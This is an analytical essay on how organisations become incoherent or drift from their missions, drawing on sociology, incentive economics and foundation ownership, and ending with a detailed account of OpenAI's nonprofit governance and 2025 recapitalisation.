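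The choice of organisations could also have produced the pattern. One reader pointed out that the list contained well-known institutions, and that both intelligence and coherence help an institution become well known. An organisation that lacks both will rarely become famous, so famous organisations that lack one will tend to have the other. The list would then show a negative correlation even if the two qualities were unrelated among organisations in general.

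One commenter on a critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that the survey's instructions mixed two kinds of incoherence, having many complicated goals and having parts that work against one another. Raters could reasonably call a university incoherent because it teaches students, studies volcanoes and runs a hospital, though these goals need not conflict. They could say the same of a government that subsidises tobacco growers while paying for anti-smoking campaigns, but the government, unlike the university, is wasting its ability because its policies undermine each other.

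Even real incoherence may not make an organisation weaker overall. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By this measure, a firm of ten people who direct 90% of their effort at a common goal applies the effort of nine people to it. A firm of 10,000 that directs only 30% applies the effort of 3,000, over 300 times as much. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion made the same point about Google, which he thought was less coherent but far more capable than when it had fewer than ten employees.

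This seems the most important reply to the survey. People worry about how much a powerful organisation can change the world, and a low coherence score does not measure that, since a parliament that constantly reverses itself can still start a war.

Sohl-Dickstein proposed a less subjective measure that would be more useful for organisations than people's rankings. Researchers could identify an organisation's scarcest resource, such as money or staff time, and estimate how much of it goes on activities not directly linked to the mission. Some activities, such as fundraising, would be awkward to classify. He also speculated that people may form mission-driven organisations in order to act more coherently than they do alone. His survey did not test that idea, but this measure could help to do so.

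### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The 2026 follow-up replaced opinions with measurements, though only for AI models. Hägele and colleagues gave each model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, while variance is the part that changes. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes are completely inconsistent scores 1.

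The clearest finding was that models' errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, so these results are a weak guide to later systems.

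The LessWrong post objected that the measure is a ratio, so it does not show how large the errors are. A model with tiny errors counts as highly incoherent if most of them come from variance, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argued that the experiments could not support conclusions about superintelligent AI. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications and that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured. The paper now calls it "error-incoherence".

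The distinction between bias and variance still helps in thinking about organisations. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from one model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. Hospitals do something similar when they have two doctors read the same scan. Suppose a single reading has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, so variance makes up 90% of the error. Averaging nine independent readings cuts the variance to 1 and its share of the error to 50%, but does not change the bias.

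Organisations use many procedures to catch errors, including second signatures, committees and standard forms. These catch one person's slip much more reliably than a habit that colleagues share. If doctors order unnecessary scans for the fees, for example, a second doctor with the same incentive will probably approve them. A well-run organisation may therefore make fewer errors than its members would alone, but a larger share of its remaining errors may push in the same direction.

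### What incoherence means for control

Evidence suggests that a typical large organisation is not a single-minded maximiser. Its departments may have conflicting aims, its decisions may contradict one another, and its staff may undo one another's work. These conflicts give outsiders some protection. A company whose managers disagree will find it hard to carry out a harmful plan that takes ten years and requires everyone's silence, and a regulator can often find allies inside.

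But incoherence interferes with good aims as well as bad ones. A board that orders a company to put safety first depends on the same quarrelling departments to do it. The sales team may not keep a promise that the legal department made. Incoherent organisations can also do great damage by accident, as when two teams at a chemical plant each assume that the other has checked a valve.

More checking and clearer responsibilities help with errors that vary from one occasion to the next. But errors that are consistently in the same direction require a change in what the organisation rewards or who controls it, and better coordination may make them worse.

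The hospital vote also shows how contradictory majorities give power to whoever sets the agenda. A chair who wants the sale can have the trustees vote on the two conditions and treat the results as deciding the sale, while a chair who opposes it can put only the sale to a vote. Neither has to change anyone's mind or break a rule, so a mission that depends on the board's judgement also depends on who chooses what the board votes on.

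An organisation can pursue one goal quite consistently even if it is incoherent about most others. For example, very few of a university's department heads ever ask for a smaller budget, even though they may disagree for decades about teaching, research and admissions.

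## How a mission gives way to the organisation's own interests

People throughout an organisation usually share an interest in its income, its jobs and its survival, and this interest can pull the organisation away from its mission. Sociologists and economists have described several ways this happens, most of which start from something the organisation needs, such as skilled leaders, reliable staff or local allies.

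### Leaders who become hard to replace

The best-known account comes from the sociologist Robert Michels, who studied the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) before the First World War. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), the SPD was the first socialist party with a million members, and Michels belonged to it from 1902 to 1907. The party stood for equality and democracy, so if oligarchy, meaning rule by a few, could take hold there, it could probably take hold anywhere.

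Michels, in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book *Political Parties*, starts from the problem that ten thousand members cannot meet in one room to settle every question, so they choose delegates. Young labour movements kept these delegates under tight control. Many early English unions picked them in rotation or by lot. Italian farm workers would not let a representative negotiate over wages without written authority signed by every member. They also opened the accounts to all members, partly so that anyone could learn bookkeeping and take over the leadership.

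These arrangements fell out of use as the work became more complicated. Delegates had to understand labour law, public finance and parliamentary procedure, and a member chosen by lot could not learn all this in a week. Experienced leaders became indispensable, which Michels considered the main source of their power. They could get their way by threatening to leave. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned after falling out with their party's members over a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

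Leaders also influenced who could succeed them and what members could read. In some German localities, they took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and ordinary members often failed to notice. Leaders pressed colleagues they suspected of rebellion to give up independent journals and write only for official ones. When young socialists started a movement of their own, the party and the unions set up a committee to guide it and gave the young socialists four of the twelve seats.

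Michels summed up his theory as "Who says organization, says oligarchy", and it became known as the iron law of oligarchy. Oligarchy doesn't necessarily lead to mission drift, because a leader whom nobody can remove may be devoted to the mission, perhaps more so than the members are. Michels therefore needed the further claim that holding office changes people. Jacobin's critique accepts much of this. Workers who become full-time party officials typically stop being working class, and the party gives them social mobility and relative affluence. Anything that endangers the party then endangers their livelihood too, which gives them a reason to avoid risks that the mission might require.

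Michels predicted that organisation would make even the most revolutionary party conservative. In August 1914, three years after his book appeared, the SPD's deputies voted for the loans that paid for Germany's war, although the party had long opposed militarism. The vote fits his prediction, but many ordinary members supported the war too, so the deputies may have been following them.

Michels's evidence is also weak because it consists mostly of examples that fit his theory. He attributed some of the German members' obedience to national character, which would make the SPD a poor guide to organisations elsewhere. May (1965), in *Democracy, Organization, Michels*, argued that the book gives a favourable account of how compatible organisation and democracy are. That reading is hard to reconcile with Michels's slogan, but he did concede that members who cannot do without leaders can still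 replace them, and he wrote that the real question was how much democracy is possible at a given moment.

### The printers who kept two parties

The International Typographical Union, which represented printers in the United States and Canada, was an exception to Michels's law. For the first half of the twentieth century, two lasting parties ran rival candidates for its top posts, and sitting officers quite often lost. The sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the union's history and interviewed several hundred of its New York members for *Union Democracy* (1956).

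They traced the competition to a combination of conditions. One was that a defeated officer could go back to the print shop without losing much, because printers earned good wages, had a high standing among manual workers, and lived much as their officers did. An SPD official who lost his post might have to return to the factory floor, so he had far more reason to cling to it.

Printers also spent much of their free time together, partly because many of them worked at night. They had clubs, lodges and sports teams that the union's officers did not control, where a future rival could become known and learn to run things. The union had grown out of existing local unions that kept a good deal of independence, so an opposition could hold a large local branch while out of power nationally. Strict seniority rules made it hard to punish a critic by taking away his work. The parties also owed something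 to luck, since they grew out of a nineteenth-century quarrel over secret societies within the union.

One union is enough to refute a law that allows no exceptions, but Michels's claim still holds as a tendency. Lipset and his colleagues chose the printers' union because it was unusual, and they were nearly as pessimistic as Michels about most other organisations. A single case also cannot show which of these conditions mattered most. Fixed terms alone would remove leaders on schedule but would not produce an opposition able to replace them.

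Applying the example to charities or public agencies raises a further difficulty. Elections kept the union's leaders loyal to printers, whom the union existed to serve. If a charity for refugees let its staff elect the director, the director would have good reason to be loyal to the staff.

### Rules that become ends

Junior staff can also displace a mission, by following the organisation's rules too faithfully. In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1957) explained how this "displacement of goals" happens. A bureaucracy needs its officials to behave predictably, so it encourages strict devotion to the rules, often more than the work requires. Merton compared this excess to the safety margin that an engineer builds into a bridge. Officials gradually come to treat the rules as absolute and forget that they serve a purpose. They then adapt badly to cases the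 rules were not written for.

His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence in the United States. The naturalisation bureau ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition. The bureau made this seemingly absurd decision because counting the expedition's base as American soil would have meant taking a position on an international question outside its authority. Any general rule will produce some hard cases like this one. Goal displacement is a better explanation when officials no longer look for a lawful way to serve the rule's purpose.

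Merton thought that bureaucratic careers encourage this attitude. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension reward officials for conforming and give them a common interest in defending their position. He cited a report that officials who felt slighted by a newly elected superior would withhold information until he made mistakes, or bring him more documents than he could sign, let alone read. He thought officials resist change out of pride in their way of working as well as self-interest, and resent changes that others impose on them, so compensating them for lost privileges may not be enough to win them over.

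Loosening the rules also carries a risk. Merton's earlier article, *Social Structure and Anomie*, describes two extremes. At one, activities that began as means become ends in themselves. At the other, a group's members care so much about the goal that they will use any technique that promises to achieve it. If a charity tries to cut red tape by telling its staff that only results count, some staff may fabricate them.

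### Buying support with part of the mission

An organisation may also give up part of its purpose in return for allies. The sociologist Philip Selznick described such a case in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). The United States government had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the American South. Private electricity companies opposed it, so it needed local support. Its leaders ran their farming programme through institutions that farmers already knew, chiefly the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, and presented this as grass-roots democracy.

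Selznick called the process co-optation. An organisation brings outside groups into its leadership or policy-making to ward off threats to its stability or existence, but the newcomers may acquire real influence. The agricultural colleges had close ties to the Farm Bureau, which mainly represented better-off farmers. On Selznick's account, the farming programme neglected tenants and Black farmers, and the TVA ended up opposing other federal agencies that were trying to help the rural poor. In return, it gained local allies who helped protect its electricity programme.

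Whether this was a bad bargain depends on what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. If the TVA would otherwise have collapsed, the valley might have had neither cheap electricity nor a fair farming programme. Selznick returned to the subject in a talk fifty years after his book came out. Hirsch, Baol and colleagues (2015), in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, report that he warned against separating an organisation's means from its moral ends, and against letting co-optation compromise too many of its goals. The second warning suggests he thought some compromise was acceptable.

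The sociologist Richard Colignon disputed Selznick's explanation. His history of the TVA, *Power Plays*, puts more weight on conflicts within Roosevelt's New Deal and on "ruthless domination" than on gradual adjustment to local interests. The difference matters for designing safeguards, because regular reviews might catch gradual adjustment, but if one faction defeats another, the winners will probably control the reviews. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, though, since *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits Selznick's own book with inspiring scholars to study organisations as places where interest groups struggle for power.

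### Dependence on funders

A funder can gain similar influence without joining any committee. Lawrence Lessig developed his idea of institutional corruption in *Republic, Lost* (2011), with the United States Congress as his main case. Members of Congress should depend on voters, but they also depend on the small number of people who fund their campaigns. Lessig estimated that members spent between 30% and 70% of their time raising money. A politician who spends that long calling donors soon learns which opinions they like. She may adjust her own before anyone asks, without making a bargain that a prosecutor could discover.

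An obvious objection to Lessig's theory is that donors give to politicians who already agree with them. In 2003, the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about forty studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress, and most found no significant effect. Lessig answers that much of the influence comes earlier, when money affects who can afford to run for office and which bills never reach a vote. This seems plausible, and it fits the example of the hospital trustees, where the chair's choice of questions could decide the outcome. But it makes his theory harder to test, because researchers have no voting records for bills that never reached a vote.

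The same thing can happen in a charity that gets most of its income from one foundation. The director may stop proposing projects that the foundation would probably find dull, and the foundation may never hear of them. Neither has done anything wrong. A useful check is whether the charity could survive losing its largest funder. If it could not, it will be hard in practice to tell whether the charity is following its stated purpose or the funder's tastes.

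### Who gets hired and promoted

These pressures last longer when they change who works in the organisation. In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations choose applicants who fit in, and those who do not fit tend to leave. An organisation that already leans towards fundraising will therefore attract and keep people who like fundraising.

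Michels had noticed something similar at the Berlin school where the SPD and the unions trained future officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement. Of the other 89, 49 found jobs in it directly after the course and 40 went back to manual work. Michels thought paid posts drew in the most talented members and left the rest with nobody able to lead an opposition.

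A mild preference in promotions can have a large effect when it operates at every level. Suppose that half of a charity's junior staff care most about its programmes and half care most about fundraising, and that those who favour fundraising are 1.5 times as likely to be promoted at each level. After four promotions, they outnumber the others by 1.5⁴ to 1, or about five to one, and make up 84% of the directors, who will choose the next promotion panels. This happens without anyone changing their mind, and every panel could defend its choices, since the charity does need money.

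### Paying for what is easy to measure

Promotion panels need evidence, and money raised is easier to count than suffering relieved. *Governing AI Agents* lists incentive design, alongside monitoring and enforcement, among the conventional solutions to principal–agent problems. But in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that an incentive can make the problem worse when a job has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them.

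In their model, an employee divides her effort among tasks, and her employer pays a salary plus a bonus for each unit of measured output. A larger bonus draws more effort into the measured task, but some of this effort comes out of the others. For one measured task and one unmeasured task, the best bonus can be written in simplified form as

bonus = (Bₘ − d × B_q) / (1 + k).

Here Bₘ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, and B_q is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The term d is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The term k is larger when the measure is noisier or the employee dislikes risk more. If the displaced work is worth as much as the extra measured work, the numerator is zero, so the best bonus is zero.

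A small example shows how this leads to drift. An employee of a mission-driven organisation divides a ten-hour day between m hours of measured work and q hours of mission work that nobody measures. Her day is worth 2√(mq) to the mission, so it is worth nothing unless she does some of both.

| Hours of measured work (m) | Hours of mission work (q) | Value to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
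| 6 | 4 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An even split is best. If her pay depends on m alone and she does not mind which work she does, she will spend all ten hours on m, and the day will be worth nothing to the mission. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed salary can be the best contract even when one of the tasks is easy to measure. This assumes that salaried staff will do a reasonable amount of each task without a bonus, which may not be true in some jobs. Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing the tasks between jobs. A charity could then pay fundraisers by results and nurses a salary.

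Early drift does little damage in this example. When the employee moves the first hour away from mission work, the value falls by only 2%, while measured work rises by 20%. Moving the last hour destroys all the remaining value. If she moves x hours from the even split, the value is 2√(25 − x²), or roughly 10 − x²/5 when x is small, so doubling a small shift roughly quadruples the loss. A manager who sees measured work rise by a fifth would find a 2% loss easy to excuse, and might not notice it. The early losses are small because the organisation started from the best split. Each further hour does more damage, but by then the staff are used to excusing the losses.

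The example also illustrates Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, warning that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policy-makers use it for control. Suppose all staff habitually split their time evenly between measured and unmeasured work. Someone who works eight hours does four hours of measured work and produces a value of 8, and someone who works twelve does six and produces 12. Measured work then predicts value perfectly, so it looks like an ideal basis for pay. Once the organisation pays for it, the person who works twelve hours spends all twelve on measured work and produces no value.

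Real employees can go further and falsify the measure. In 2014, inspectors from the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined its hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, where short waiting times counted towards managers' bonuses and pay rises. According to the hospital's figures, a sample of 226 veterans had waited an average of 24 days for a first appointment, but the inspectors put the true average at 115 days. They also found about 1,700 waiting veterans who were not on the official list.

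### Telling drift from a change of plan

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to depart from their original plans. The American charity now known as March of Dimes began in 1938 as a campaign against polio. A successful vaccine arrived in 1955, and in 1958 the charity turned to birth defects. It had largely achieved its first aim and it changed course openly, although the change also let its staff keep their jobs, which may have been part of the motive.

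Such a change is probably legitimate if somebody who cared about the stated purpose, but had no stake in the organisation, would have made the same decision with the same information. Outsiders cannot test this directly, but they can look for signs.

| What to check | Sign of a change of plan | Sign of drift |
|---|---|---|
| When leaders explain the change | Before they make it | After outsiders notice it |
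| Their main reason | A new fact about the problem | A new fact about income or rivals |
| Effect on insiders | They give up money, posts or influence | They gain money, posts or influence |
| The new commitment | As easy to check as the old one | Vaguer than the old one |
| What would reverse the change | Leaders name a result in advance | Leaders name nothing |

These signs can mislead, because good decisions often benefit insiders too, and a new fact about income may be a sound reason to close a project. The wording of the new commitment is probably the most useful sign, because anyone can compare it with the old one on the day of the change. If a housing charity replaces a promise of 500 homes a year with a promise to "promote housing opportunity", nobody will be able to tell whether it has failed.

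Outsiders can learn more from a series of changes than from a single one. Revisions to a mission, like the errors in the previous section, can vary in direction or always push the same way. If changes were independent and equally likely to help or hurt insiders, six in a row would all help insiders only once in 64 times. Real changes are not independent, since one shortage of money may cause several, so such a run is a reason to investigate but does not prove drift. Outsiders should also compare the organisation with its founding documents, not only with how it was a year earlier. In the ten-hour example, a year-on-year comparison would at first show a loss of only 2%, even if the organisation was on its way to doing no mission work.

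### When money and survival serve the mission

Leaders accused of mission drift often reply that money and survival are means to the mission. A clinic, for example, cannot treat anyone if it goes bankrupt, and it can treat more people if it grows. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, made a version of this argument when it added a for-profit arm.

The argument can be right. Suppose the organisation in the ten-hour example spends eight hours on measured work for a year, and the extra income pays for a second employee, giving it twenty hours. If it then returns to an even split, it produces a value of 20, twice what it could have produced before. Even if it never returns, and spends sixteen hours on measured work and four on the mission, it produces 16, so it has drifted but still does more good than it did with an even split of ten hours. But if it ends up with nineteen hours of measured work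 and one of mission work, it produces less than 9, which is less than the 10 it could have produced without growing.

Growth can therefore hide drift. An organisation whose output towards its mission rises from 10 to 16 can truthfully report that it has never done more, although its present resources could produce 20. To judge the defence, outsiders need to compare the organisation's current output with what it could produce now, as well as with what it produced before. They also need to count any harm done in raising the money, which this simple formula leaves out. For example, a clinic that funds free care by selling useless scans harms the patients who buy them.

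Leaders who defend growth as a way to do more for the mission later can make that defence easier to check by saying in advance how much money they need, what mission work it will pay for, and by when. If a charity's directors promise to open ten clinics once its reserves reach £20 million, donors will be able to see whether they kept their word. Directors who say only that the charity must grow now to help more people later can repeat this every year, however large it becomes. Keeping an organisation alive serves the mission only if closing it would leave the mission worse off, so leaders could also state when they would merge with another body or give the remaining money away.

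## Control by a nonprofit or foundation

Leaders who promise to spend a company's profits on its mission are more likely to do so if someone with no claim on those profits can dismiss them. Nonprofit control is meant to arrange this by giving a nonprofit or foundation the votes that appoint the company's directors. The nonprofit or foundation has no owners and may not distribute profit, so the people who run it should have little to gain if the company abandons its mission.

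### How the arrangement works

A nonprofit may earn a surplus of any size, but it must spend that surplus on its stated purpose. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the non-distribution constraint. It forbids dividends but allows salaries, and it does not by itself prevent other rewards, such as prestige or a contract for a director's own firm.

The nonprofit's directors vote its shares, those votes choose the company's directors, and the company's directors choose the chief executive. The nonprofit's control depends on how many votes its shares carry, which may differ from how much of the company they represent. If each share has one vote and a nonprofit owns 51 of a company's 100 shares, it can elect the board. If the company then sells 20 new shares to investors, the nonprofit owns 51 of 120, or 42.5%, and the other shareholders can outvote it. In Engadget's *OpenAI’s new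 for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*, the law professor Michael Dorff recommends a more stable design, in which the company creates a special class of share with the right to elect most of the directors and gives all of it to the nonprofit. The company can then issue new ordinary shares without weakening the nonprofit's control.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the capital of the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, because the company's shares carry unequal votes. In October 2025, after the foundation and the board disagreed about how far to renew the board, the chair and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation's chair, a former chief executive of the company, became the company's chair as well. The foundation clearly had real power over the company, but it used that power because the company was losing ground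 to competitors. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether a foundation would act as firmly for a charitable purpose.

### Who can enforce the purpose

Shareholders can sue directors who neglect their interests. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help may be too numerous or scattered to act. In the United States, a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, is usually responsible for holding a nonprofit's directors to account. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Members of the public generally have no right to sue, and donors have one only in some circumstances.

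Attorneys general have few staff to oversee charities. In *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (2016), Cindy Lott and colleagues counted the equivalent of about 355 full-time staff doing this work across all the states, which together have well over a million charities.

An attorney general may also have other interests. In 2002, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and funds a school for poor children, decided to sell the company. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, persuaded a court to block the sale because it might harm the town of Hershey, whose residents could vote for him. He may have been right about the town, but the trust's beneficiaries were the school's pupils. The legal scholars Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff later estimated that abandoning the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, and the trust owned roughly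 a third of the shares.

The arrangement itself has two further weaknesses. If the same people sit on both boards, the nonprofit can dismiss the company's directors only if those people vote to dismiss themselves. If the nonprofit's wealth consists mostly of shares in the company, anything that lowers the share price also reduces what the nonprofit can give away. Its directors can then oppose a costly safety measure while sincerely believing that they are protecting the charity.

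### The record of foundation-owned companies

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where more than a thousand foundations own businesses. Foundations there hold controlling stakes in Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. American examples are rarer, partly because tax law since 1969 has generally stopped a private foundation from holding more than 20% of a company's voting shares.

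*Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose, 2004) found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others. Standard economic theory predicts that they will do badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company thrives, and no rival can buy the company and replace poor managers. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and three colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies also survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often.

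Supporters of foundation ownership often cite Danish data in which foundation-owned companies are about six times as likely as others to last forty years. Selection probably explains part of the gap, because a founder can give a company to a foundation only if the company still exists.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one new company in five is sturdy, with a 1% chance of failing each year, and that the rest are fragile, with an 8% chance. About 16% of new companies would last forty years. Now suppose that founders whose companies reach the age of thirty give them to foundations, and that the change of owner has no effect. Most of the fragile companies would have failed by then, so about 47% of the donated ones would last another forty years. Foundation ownership would seem to almost triple a company's chance of lasting forty years. Researchers can compare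 companies of the same age, size and industry, but they cannot easily measure whatever made a founder think a company was worth preserving.

Some of the difference may be real. Companies with less debt are less likely to go bankrupt. Many companies end when another company buys them, and a foundation can refuse to sell. This makes survival a rather weak measure of success, since refusing every offer prolongs a company's life whether or not the company does any good.

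The Danish studies mostly measure commercial results, and many Danish foundations list their company's health among their purposes. The studies are therefore evidence against the common objection that nonprofit control ruins businesses. They are much weaker evidence on whether it keeps a company to a mission that costs money.

*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) scored Danish foundations on how separate they were from the companies they owned, for example in whether the two had different directors. Companies performed better when they were more separate from their foundations. This correlation does not prove that separate boards improve performance, because successful companies may find it easier to attract outside directors, but it is a reason to doubt that sharing directors is harmless.

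### OpenAI's first structures

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is the most prominent test of nonprofit control over a company whose mission could conflict with its profits. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory that would benefit humanity without needing to make money. Its backers announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

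Training advanced AI models required far more than that. According to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), OpenAI's lawyers presented evidence that Musk agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm with major investors. He left the board that year.

In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary capped early investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The Conversation reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, without getting a seat on the nonprofit's board. On paper, this structure gave the mission strong protection, because investors had no vote on who ran the nonprofit and the subsidiary's governing documents put its duty to the mission ahead of any duty to make a profit.

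### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two were Altman and Brockman. Nobody seriously disputed that the board had the legal power to dismiss him.

Within days, Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. On 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair.

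The board had the votes, but the company could not run without its staff and the computing power Microsoft supplied, and Altman's supporters controlled both. Michels had described Italian socialist deputies who got their way by threatening to resign. OpenAI's staff also had a financial motive. The nonprofit trying to govern them could not distribute profit, but they could become rich from the company's success, and they were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued it at around $86 billion.

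The directors barely explained their decision, which limits what can be concluded from the episode. Staff might have accepted the dismissal if the board had set out its evidence on the first day. Toner later said that Altman had withheld information from the directors, who learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

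### The plan to end nonprofit control

Investors then pressed for a more conventional company. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it restructured within two years. That December, it proposed a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own some of the shares and pursue charitable projects in areas such as health and education. OpenAI argued that investors providing this much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

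Former employees, unions, charities and Musk objected. In April 2025, nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then OpenAI had changed the plan. On 5 May it announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Taylor said the company had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

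If either of the two attorneys general had sued, OpenAI's restructuring might have missed the investors' deadline. Attorneys general probably have the most influence at such moments, because a company in a hurry will concede a lot to avoid a lawsuit. Once the deal is complete, the attorneys general have to look for breaches.

### The memorandum's conditions

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which exchanged its old ownership rights for ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The recapitalisation also removed the caps on investors' profits. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, with conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI contains most of the same conditions in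 more detail.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation alone appoints them, and it can remove them | Applies only while the Foundation holds special "Class N" shares, which its board may give up |
| Safety and security decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' finances | Does not cover other decisions, such as pricing |
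| Safety and Security Committee | It belongs to the Foundation and can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Only its chair must have no seat on the company's board |
| Overlapping boards | Within a year, a second director will serve only on the Foundation's board | All the others may serve on both |
| Independence | Most of the company's directors will be independent | The company's board judges who has a compromising interest |
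| Resources | The company will provide the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge | Sets no minimum |
| Reporting | The company will publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year | Does not list what the report must contain |
| Major changes | The Foundation will give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights | Gives the attorney general notice but no veto |

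The attorney general may also hire experts to review such changes at the Foundation's expense. Senior company staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes. In return, the attorney general promised not to object to the recapitalisation, provided that the information OpenAI gave him was accurate. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, 2025), Bonta said the concessions would ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

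The memorandum gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, but both the Foundation and the shareholders can remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates who had opposed the original plan, explains that shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. It would therefore be difficult for shareholders to override the Foundation, though it would become easier as new share issues shrank the Foundation's stake.

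The Foundation's financial interests are harder to separate from its judgement. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion. If the safety committee delayed a model and this cut the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper. That is twice the $1 billion minimum that, according to Observer, it planned to invest in its programmes during 2026. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant could favour speed over caution. A director could reasonably answer that more money means more medical research, but that argument also makes the conflict hard for people inside the Foundation to see.

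### The word "safely"

About a year after the deal, campaigners published *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's conduct. It alleges that OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from its mission during the restructuring, based on the company's tax forms. A scholar of nonprofit accountability noted in The Conversation that the forms for 2022 and 2023 gave OpenAI's mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The form for 2024, made public in November 2025, gives it as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

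The wording on the form changed, but the newer wording was already in the OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. According to the memorandum, the legal mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation is unchanged. OpenAI also still says on its website that its mission requires advancing safety alongside capability. The charge that OpenAI removed safety from its legal purpose is therefore overstated.

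The scholar argues that it will be hard to hold directors accountable for safety if the mission does not mention it. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions partly answers this, but only if they read the mission as covering safety, as Delaware's attorney general did when she said it included AI's "safe development". The nonprofit's Class N shares let it appoint every director whatever its stake, so the scholar was less careful in claiming that a 26% stake means it gave up nearly three-quarters of its control.

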